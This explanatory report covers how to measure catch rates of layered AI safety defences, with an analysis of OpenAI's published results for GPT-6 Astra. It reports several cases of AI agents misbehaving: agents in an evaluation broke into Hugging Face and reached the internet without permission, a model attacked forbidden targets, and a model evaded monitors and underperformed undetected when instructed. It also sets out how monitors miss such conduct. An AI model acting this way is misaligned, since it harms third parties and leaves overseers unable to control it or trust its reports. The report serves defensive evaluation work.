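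## How can catch rates be measured in live traffic, where misses go unseen?

The tests so far all began with a known list of attacks, but a deployed stack's logs show only the attacks it caught. A stack that blocks 950 attacks in a month has a catch rate of 95% if attackers sent 1,000 and 48% if they sent 2,000, and its logs look the same either way. A rise in blocked attacks could mean that a layer has improved or that more people are attacking.

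The logs are also a poor measure of each layer's catch rate, because they record only the first layer to block each attack. Someone has to remove the false alarms from the blocked requests before the operator can count even the catches.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because disease registries omit the cases that doctors missed. According to *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, this is one of the main reasons they adopted capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals.

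### Estimating the total from the overlap

An ecologist catches and tags 100 animals, releases them, and later catches a second group. If a quarter of the second group have tags, the first catch probably took about a quarter of the population, which makes about 400 animals. Two layers can play the part of the two catches:

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by C) / caught by both

In the invented set of 1,000 attacks, layer A catches 800, layer C catches 720, and 600 attacks are caught by both. C therefore catches 75% of what A catches. If C did equally well on the attacks that A misses, its 720 catches would be 75% of the total, and the total would be 960. The two layers catch 920 different attacks between them, so the formula implies that both miss 40, when they actually both miss 80.

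The estimate is too low because C catches only 60% of the attacks that A misses. Layers that tend to miss the same attacks also tend to catch the same ones. This raises the formula's denominator and lowers the estimated total, so the method makes a stack with overlapping layers look better than it is. The other pairs in the example give even worse estimates.

| Pair | Estimated total | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
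|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 949 | 19 | 70 |
| A and C | 960 | 40 | 80 |
| B and C | 919 | 19 | 100 |

Two of these totals can't be right, since the three layers together caught 950 attacks. An operator with a third layer can sometimes notice the error this way.

A rough idea of the overlap is enough to improve the estimate. In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) estimated how many people inject drugs in Brussels from three samples that may not have been independent. They set limits on the odds ratio between samples instead of assuming it was 1. In the example, the odds that C catches an attack are 3 to 1 if A catches it and 1.5 to 1 if A misses it, so the odds ratio is 2. Multiplying the estimated 40 joint misses by 2 gives the correct 80. An operator can't calculate this ratio from live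 logs, because it depends on the unseen attacks. But if offline tests suggested a ratio between 1 and 3, the operator could report a range of 40 to 120 joint misses.

With three layers, a standard formula allows for overlap between each pair:

missed by all = (A only × B only × C only × all three) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

This gives 22 attacks missed by all three layers, but the true number is 50. The formula assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same whether C catches the attack or misses it. Here it is 2.2 for the attacks that C catches and 5 for those it misses. Live data can't reveal this difference, because the second figure also depends on the unseen attacks. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show that models that fit the recorded cases equally well can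 give arbitrarily different totals. They advise against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption behind it.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors look for faults in the same document, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults remain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared such estimates with real inspection data and found that they tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Many AI stacks have only three or four layers that read the same material.

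Disease surveillance has the same weakness. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses two sources to estimate coverage, the share of true cases that a source detects, which is equivalent to a catch rate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that hospital doctors whose diagnoses enter one database often report cases to the others too, so the sources overlap and the estimated case totals are too low. It recommends using at least three sources.

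*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs separate counts of the defects each inspector alone found and those both found. An AI security stack that blocks at the first catch doesn't record these counts, so the operator has to run the layers in shadow mode.

False alarms can also greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, and two unrelated layers each catch 80 of the attacks and flag 1% of the harmless requests. Each layer flags about 10,080 requests, and both flag about 164. If nobody removes the false alarms, the formula gives an estimate of about 620,000 attacks.

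Finally, some attacks may be invisible to both layers. If attackers sent another 1,000 poisoned documents that neither A nor C received, no number in the formula would change, so the estimated total would still be 960.

### Planting attacks

An operator who plants test attacks in live traffic knows how many there were, and so can calculate what share of them was caught. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. At many European airports, officers whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

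*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, compared with about 80% and 90% in earlier studies it cites. Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the planted images for realism. About 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when the threat was in a bag.

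If screeners recognise these images because they look wrong, the hit rate overstates how well they would detect a real weapon. But even if they caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the rest would still be about 82%. A larger uncertainty is whether a real attacker would hide a weapon in a way the image library doesn't include.

Computer security has a similar method called breach-and-attack simulation, in which software runs known attacks against a working network and records which ones the defences block or detect. The operator of an AI stack could do the same with test accounts and simulated tools, so that a successful attack does no damage. Because the attacks pass through the deployed system, the tests would also reveal a layer that had stopped working or a judge whose model had changed without notice.

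The resulting catch rate applies only to attacks like those planted. Suppose an operator plants 900 familiar jailbreaks, of which the stack catches 99%, and 100 indirect injections, of which it catches 40%. The overall catch rate is 93%. If real attackers use the two methods equally often, the stack catches only about 70% of their attacks. The operator could correct for this if they knew the real mix, but the logs show only the attacks that the stack caught, and injections are underrepresented among those.

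Planted attacks also affect the people who look for them. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and that planted images help by making threats appear more often and giving screeners feedback. The same may be true of people who review escalated AI requests. If so, they would catch a larger share of attacks in a test full of them than on an ordinary day, unless the operator kept planting attacks.

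### Reading a sample of what got through

Human reviewers can look for real leaks among the requests the stack allowed. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the stack catches 95. The other five are among the nearly one million requests it let through. If reviewers read 1,000 of these at random each day, they will find a leak about once every 200 days.

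Even a sample with no leaks can be consistent with a low catch rate. If 1,000 sampled requests are all harmless, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the share of attacks in the traffic that got through. That could still mean nearly 3,000 leaks a day, and the stack's 95 catches would then be a catch rate of only 3%.

Reviewers find more leaks if they concentrate on suspicious requests. Suppose a classifier scores everything the stack allowed, and three of the five daily leaks are among the 10,000 requests with the highest scores. Reviewers who read 1,000 of those 10,000 each day would find a leak about every three days, 60 times as often as with a random sample of the same size.

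They then have to correct for having chosen suspicious requests. They read one in ten of the high-scoring requests, so each leak they find there represents ten. Finding nine leaks in 30 days would mean about 90 in this group, or three a day. Riz à Porta and colleagues made the same kind of correction. To get enough missed images to study, they made these a quarter of their sample instead of about a tenth, then adjusted the results.

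The other two daily leaks have low scores. If the reviewers also read 1,000 low-scoring requests a day, they would probably find no leaks in a month, and finding none in 30,000 requests would rule out only a rate above about 100 low-scoring leaks a day. Even if the estimate of three high-scoring leaks a day were exact, the operator would know only that the catch rate was between 48% and 97%.

Scores from the stack's own layers can reveal attacks that fell just short of a cut-off, but an attack that looked harmless to every layer will be near the bottom of the list. A detector that works differently is more likely to give it a high score. Reviewers also need to see enough to recognise an attack. In the insurance example, a reviewer who read only the claims officer's question would miss the poisoned note, just as the input classifier did.

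Random sampling can also make the sources used in capture-recapture independent. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) considers a community where people who think they are at high risk volunteer for testing. The volunteers aren't representative, so the design adds a small random sample of residents. Because this sample is chosen without regard to who volunteered, the two sources are independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports that combining such a sample with the cases already found often gives a much more precise total than the sample alone.

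An operator can use the same idea by counting every confirmed catch and using the sample only to estimate the leaks. But the estimate will be very imprecise unless the sample contains some leaks. A few hundred tests may be enough for a common infection, but not for attacks that make up one request in 10,000.

### What OpenAI's monitoring noticed

Operators also learn about misses when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes what its staff and monitoring tools had detected.

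| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
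| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal server failed | Responders found that agents had compromised the server and took it offline, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity | Responders stopped the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two investigations |

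The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI describes no alert of its own on those days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Separate activity directed at OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned they had already been revoked.

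Whether the monitoring caught this attack depends on what counts as one attack. If everything since May was a single attack, the monitoring flagged it several times but didn't stop it. If the July intrusion was a separate attack, every active layer missed it until the damage was done. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May was connected to the later intrusion, but acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

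The alert on 27 June also shows why an operator should measure the response separately from the detection. The security tool detected the activity, but the people who received the alert decided to let the run continue. A catch rate for the tool alone would count this as a success.

The incident is weak evidence of how well the layers around OpenAI's public products work, because many of them were switched off. The evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without the usual classifiers, system prompts or automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI later ran the automatic review on some of the recorded activity and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

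These replays resemble shadow mode, but OpenAI expanded the reasoning monitors after the incident, so the replays don't test them on unseen attacks. The report gives no false-alarm rate for either layer. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### One incident and no denominator

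All the controls running at the time missed the intrusion, which disproves any claim that nothing could get past them. We can't calculate a leak rate from it, because nobody has published how many comparable attempts the same controls stopped. Suppose a stack is claimed to leak one attack in 26,000. A leak would be strong evidence against that figure if the stack had faced only 100 attacks, since the chance of one would be about 0.4%. But we would expect about four leaks if it had faced 100,000.

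Collecting more incident reports doesn't reveal the catch rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported failures of AI agents, warns that its counts can't show how effective any control is, because people seldom report the controls that worked. It also records each event once, however many victims there were.

Public incidents are also a biased sample of misses, because somebody had to discover them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 AI incidents with verifiable public sources and finds that monitoring raised no alert in 19 of them. People found these failures through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and a month (720 hours) for failures in how organisations evaluated their systems. Undiscovered failures aren't in the data, so the true share without an alert is probably higher.

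OpenAI plans to add decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work. A decoy can reveal an attack that the other layers missed, but it can't show how many attacks never touch it. The probes are planted attacks, so OpenAI will know how many it sent and can calculate the share each control caught.

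## What do AI developers publish about their layers, and what would support a claim of defence in depth?

Customers and researchers can't plant attacks in a company's live traffic, so they mostly have to judge its stack by what the company publishes. OpenAI, for example, paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, and says it then "rebuilt the safety system around defense in depth". Readers need to know what evidence would support such a claim, and chemical engineers have a rule for a similar problem.

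### How process engineers count safeguards

Engineers at chemical plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that they consider one cause and one consequence at a time and compare the risk with what the company will tolerate. The basic calculation is:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

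This is the same multiplication argument, but engineers may include a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer prevents the harm when it works as designed. An independent layer doesn't rely on any part of another layer or on whatever caused the problem. According to The Petro Solutions, an engineering website, a layer is auditable if someone can check its assumed failure rate.

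Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without safeguards. An alarm and a shut-off valve each fail one time in 100, so multiplying gives an estimate of one overflow in 100,000 years. If both devices read the same level sensor, an engineer can count only one of them, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years. If a fault in that sensor causes the overflow, the engineer can count neither device, and the estimate returns to one overflow in ten years.

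Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that a safeguard may count for one hazard but not for another, and that engineers often get this wrong. The rule is also strict, since two layers that share one minor part get no partial credit, but engineers who use it don't have to estimate a beta factor.

### What a claim about an AI stack needs

The requirement that a layer be effective against a particular hazard applies directly to AI security stacks. In the insurance example, the input classifier never receives the poisoned claim note, so it can't count as a layer against that attack, however well it scores on jailbreaks that users type.

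A layer also needs to be independent of the cause of the harm, which is easier to overlook. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a layer of protection against malicious users, but it doesn't count as one when the model does something harmful that nobody asked for, because the training has already failed. A high refusal rate is therefore evidence about protection against malicious users, not about protection against harm the model initiates.

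Few AI layers would pass a strict test of independence. Nearly all the pairs in the experiments missed some attacks together more often than expected by chance, and even Yang's rule layer and judges weren't shown to be independent. But engineers need the independence rule partly because they can't cause thousands of real accidents to see how often two layers fail together. A tester can attack an AI stack thousands of times and count the joint misses, so a developer can publish that count instead of proving independence.

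The table lists what a reader would need.

| What the developer should report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every layer's verdict on the same attacks | A redundant layer looks useful |
| How many attacks all the layers miss, with a confidence interval | A small test makes layers look independent |
| A test of the assembled stack by attackers who adapt | Separate scores hide what a persistent attacker can find |
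| The whole stack's false alarms | Stricter cut-offs look like better layering |
| What the attackers knew, how often they tried, and which model and settings they faced | Nobody can repeat the test or compare it with another |
| New results after a layer changes | The figures describe a stack that no longer exists |

These results could form part of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a stack, the objective might be that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed. The argument would be that an attacker has to defeat several layers, and the evidence would be how often the layers miss the same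 attacks and how the assembled stack performs in testing. The scope would be the products, users and kinds of attack the claim covers.

### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

AI developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026, the first that OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking ability.

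Suppose a user asks Astra for help with a dangerous virus. The model may refuse. If it starts to answer, classifiers that read its internal activations may detect possible harm. The system then pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI applies this safeguard only to higher-risk uses. In every conversation, a fast classifier looks for content about biology, chemistry or hacking and passes it to a slower "safety reasoner", which can block the answer. OpenAI may later restrict or ban the account.

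Another monitor covers tasks in which Astra uses tools. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't intend. OpenAI warns that, because the monitor runs alongside the task, a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. What the monitor can do also depends on how a customer connects to Astra. In ChatGPT it can pause a conversation, but for some requests through OpenAI's programming interface it can only send an alert. An engineer doing LOPA might count the monitor as a layer in ChatGPT but not for those requests.

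OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This removes one source of overlap in the attacks they miss, but not the overlap that comes from some attacks being harder to catch than others. OpenAI doesn't report how correlated these safeguards are or how many attacks both the refusals and the monitors miss, so a reader can't tell how well the separation worked.

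The table gives some of the main results for Astra and for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

| Test | What was running | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology jailbreaks written by AI | Model alone | 5.8% refused | 97.3% refused |
| Hacking jailbreaks written by AI | Model alone | 59.0% refused | 91.5% refused |
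| OpenAI's severe biology prompts | Model alone | 94.3% answered safely | 99.8% answered safely |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests | Model with safeguards | 66.2% refused | 82.9% refused |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 prompt injections | Astra with safeguards | 27.0% success in 15 tries | 8.5% success in 15 tries |

### The model by itself

OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the two jailbreak tests, so the results are solo catch rates for the model's refusals. OpenAI says they measure only one layer of the stack. It gives 95% intervals of 95.6% to 98.7% for the biology jailbreaks and 88.4% to 94.4% for the hacking ones. The widths of these intervals suggest a few hundred prompts in each category.

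The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% overstates how much harder Astra is to attack. The AI systems that wrote the prompts had instructions to get past OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, so Sol's poor result is unsurprising. An attacker targeting Astra would look for prompts that work on Astra. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train the model.

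OpenAI also tested its models against attackers that could change their approach over several turns. It counted a defence as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models. These results are stronger evidence than those from the fixed prompts, but they still cover only the model.

### The model with its safeguards

SecureBio's test comes closest to evaluating the whole stack, and it measures both kinds of error. The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 33.8% with Sol to 17.1% with Astra, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter system.

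The 17.1% is the share of requests that weren't refused, which isn't the same as the share that produced dangerous help. SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that answers other than refusals can vary considerably in risk. The two evaluations also show why results from different test sets shouldn't be combined. The model alone answered 99.8% of OpenAI's severe prompts safely, while the model with additional safeguards refused only 82.9% of SecureBio's requests. Extra layers that only block can't lower the catch rate, so the two evaluators must have used different requests, different definitions of a catch, or both.

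In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections. If each try had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan estimates 8.5%, but its attacks came from a competition and may have been better. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say the same of Sol, so the drop from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra may not be due to the model alone.

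Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks that would make Astra violate OpenAI's policies without making it less capable. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the leak rate. OpenAI told the testers which stage of the stack had blocked an attempt, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users. If OpenAI kept those records, it already has some of the data for a table of each layer's verdicts, though a layer would have no verdict on attacks that never reached it.

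OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got a model to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. OpenAI responded with fixes and is still testing them against new and adapted attacks. The searches show that some attacks could get through the stack before the fixes, but OpenAI doesn't publish what share got through before or after.

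### Switching one safeguard on and off

OpenAI measured the effect of one safeguard by running the same kind of test with and without it. The safeguard, a confirmation policy, instructs the model when to stop and ask the user before acting. The tasks involved ordinary workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that could lead a model to take actions such as making unauthorised purchases. The table shows how often such actions occurred.

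| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented bad outcomes in 10.8% of Sol's runs but only 0.4% of Astra's. OpenAI gives no sample size for these rates, so the effect on Astra could be chance. The rate is lower because Astra avoids most of these mistakes without the policy, which leaves the policy much less to prevent, and not because the policy got worse. Similarly, an image-reading guard added little to a model that already refused most requests. A developer that measured the policy on Sol and reused the figure for Astra would greatly overstate the policy's contribution.

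Access settings can have a larger effect than the choice of model. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version with looser restrictions, called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The difference is intentional, because defenders need to check whether a flaw is exploitable. But OpenAI's list of threats includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account, and they would face only the looser restrictions. A defence-in-depth claim based on standard access wouldn't cover them.

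### Tests with classifiers switched off

Evaluators often switch off a product's classifiers to find out what the model can do. SecureBio did this when it measured Astra's biological knowledge and skills. In LOPA's terms, such a test is evidence about how severe a leak could be. A high score doesn't mean an ordinary user could get the same help, because the product has layers that the tested system lacked.

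The same caution applies to good results. In one of OpenAI's tests, models attempted very hard hacking puzzles, and the software around each puzzle contained a second target that they had no permission to attack. With production safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is evidence of its restraint in that situation, but not of how well the monitor works, because the monitor wasn't running.

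OpenAI's monitoring figures are harder to interpret. *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the launch, describes monitoring as an additional layer but gives no catch rate for any layer. It reports that a system judging the models' written reasoning raised roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

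OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so some of the drop in flags could reflect undetected misbehaviour. The test with the forbidden target makes it more likely that at least part of the improvement is real, because it checked for actual attacks on the target. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without being noticed.

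If the danger is that Astra will misbehave, a monitor that relies on Astra's written reasoning is not independent of the cause, because Astra produces that reasoning. The monitor also reads Astra's actions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To measure how much the monitor adds, a tester would need cases where Astra is known to have misbehaved, including some where its reasoning looks innocent.

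### Separate scores for the model and the monitor

OpenAI has published scores for several layers of a 2025 product that can browse the web and use other tools. *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch's critical review of the product's safeguards, cites three of these scores. The model's training averted bad outputs for 88% of inputs in one test set and 97% in another, and the monitor scored 84% on a third.

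Multiplying the miss rates would give a leak rate of 1.9% or 0.5%, depending on the figure used for training. Neither is a valid estimate, because the scores come from different test sets. The monitor may have scored 84% on cases much harder or much easier than those the model faced. Even the upper and lower limits that elementary probability sets on the leak rate don't apply, since they require both layers' miss rates on the same attacks.

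AI Lab Watch considers the layers moderately robust but thinks sophisticated users may have more success against them. It mainly doubts OpenAI's assumption that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. External testers found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then fixed, but AI Lab Watch points out that it is unclear how hard it now is to find another. Another round of testing by people with the same skill and time would help answer that.

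### An outside test of input and output filters

Outsiders can measure some layers without a developer's cooperation. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

The team chose 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before and 1,000 harmless prompts. It used the same language model on all three platforms and set every filter to its strictest level. Testing ended before 10 March 2025, so the percentages may no longer apply to these products.

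| Platform | Jailbreaks caught by input filter | Jailbreaks caught by output filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 2 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 1 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 0 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 |

The output filters caught very little, but they had nothing to catch whenever the model refused, which it often did. The filter on Platform 1 caught two harmful answers, which would be half of them if the model gave four but only 5% if it gave 40. Without the total number of harmful answers, a reader can't calculate the in-place catch rate.

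The output filters caught so few prompts that separate totals for the input and output filters are enough to estimate how many prompts would get past both, even without knowing how much their catches overlap. On Platform 1, the input filter missed 58 prompts and the output filter caught two in all, so between 56 and 58 would get past both filters. The model would then refuse some of those.

The false alarms matter more to an operator choosing between platforms. Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them questions about mathematics. An operator who saw only the catch rates would probably choose Platform 3. Unit 42 could report this trade-off because it ran every filter on the same prompts. The published scores for ChatGPT agent don't allow such a comparison.

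### What developers withhold

OpenAI says its public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains details unsuitable for publication, such as information attackers could use. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, used the full report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient. The company also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private because publishing them could be dangerous, but it has shown selected outside experts the scenarios for its current safeguards.

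Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. An attacker would benefit from the wording of successful jailbreaks, the classifiers' cut-offs, a list of topics on which the monitor does badly, or feedback on which layer blocked each attempt. A breakdown by type of attack could show which technique the defences are weakest against.

The case for withholding totals is much weaker. Suppose a developer reported that 40 of 5,000 attacks by skilled testers got past every layer, when five would be expected if the layers failed independently, and gave the false-alarm rate at the same settings. Attackers would learn that some attacks get through, which they would assume anyway, but not which ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* already reports refusal rates and the number of successful attacks for several versions of a stack.

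Against the six requirements, OpenAI's published results for Astra look like this.

| Requirement | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Every layer's verdict on the same attacks | No such results |
| Joint misses with an interval | No figure for refusals and monitors together |
| Assembled test by adaptive attackers | Searches by OpenAI and four companies, without a leak rate |
| Whole stack's false alarms | 4.7% on SecureBio's harmless biology requests |
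| Attackers, tries, model and settings | Testers' access described, but only some numbers of tries |
| New results after changes | Old jailbreaks rerun, with tests of new fixes continuing |

This supports a claim that Astra has several layers and that its refusals are much more robust than Sol's on the attacks tested. It also gives some evidence that the model with its safeguards resists attack better than before. It doesn't show how much protection the additional layers provide once the model has failed, though OpenAI may have internal evidence of this.

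### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor could get the most useful evidence without seeing any dangerous text. The developer would supply a file with one row for each attack. Each row would list a code number, the date, the broad type of attack, the model version, and each layer's verdict from a run in shadow mode. The auditor could then calculate the solo rates, unique catches and joint misses, and publish only the totals.

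The auditor would also need to check that the file is genuine and the labels are right. They could choose a few hundred rows at random, then visit the developer's premises to read those attacks and run them again. This would show whether a layer had changed since the test. If the auditor could also compare the file with the testers' original records, they could tell whether the developer had left out attacks that got through.

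The auditor should also bring new attacks, since the developer has probably fixed any weakness the old ones exposed. Even a fairly small test can show that a claim is badly wrong. Suppose a developer claims a leak rate of 1% and the auditor runs 500 independent new attacks of the same kind. If the claim were true, the auditor should expect about five leaks, and 15 or more would occur in only about one in 5,000 such audits.

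The audit would have to cover each model separately. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, less than three weeks after it released Astra. Astra failed to refuse 2.7% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, and Luna failed to refuse 26.2%. Monitors behind Luna would have about ten times as many of these attacks to catch, probably including many that Astra would have refused. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model and uses a different set of safeguards for the two smaller ones, so a joint miss rate measured on Astra's stack would not apply to Sol or Luna.
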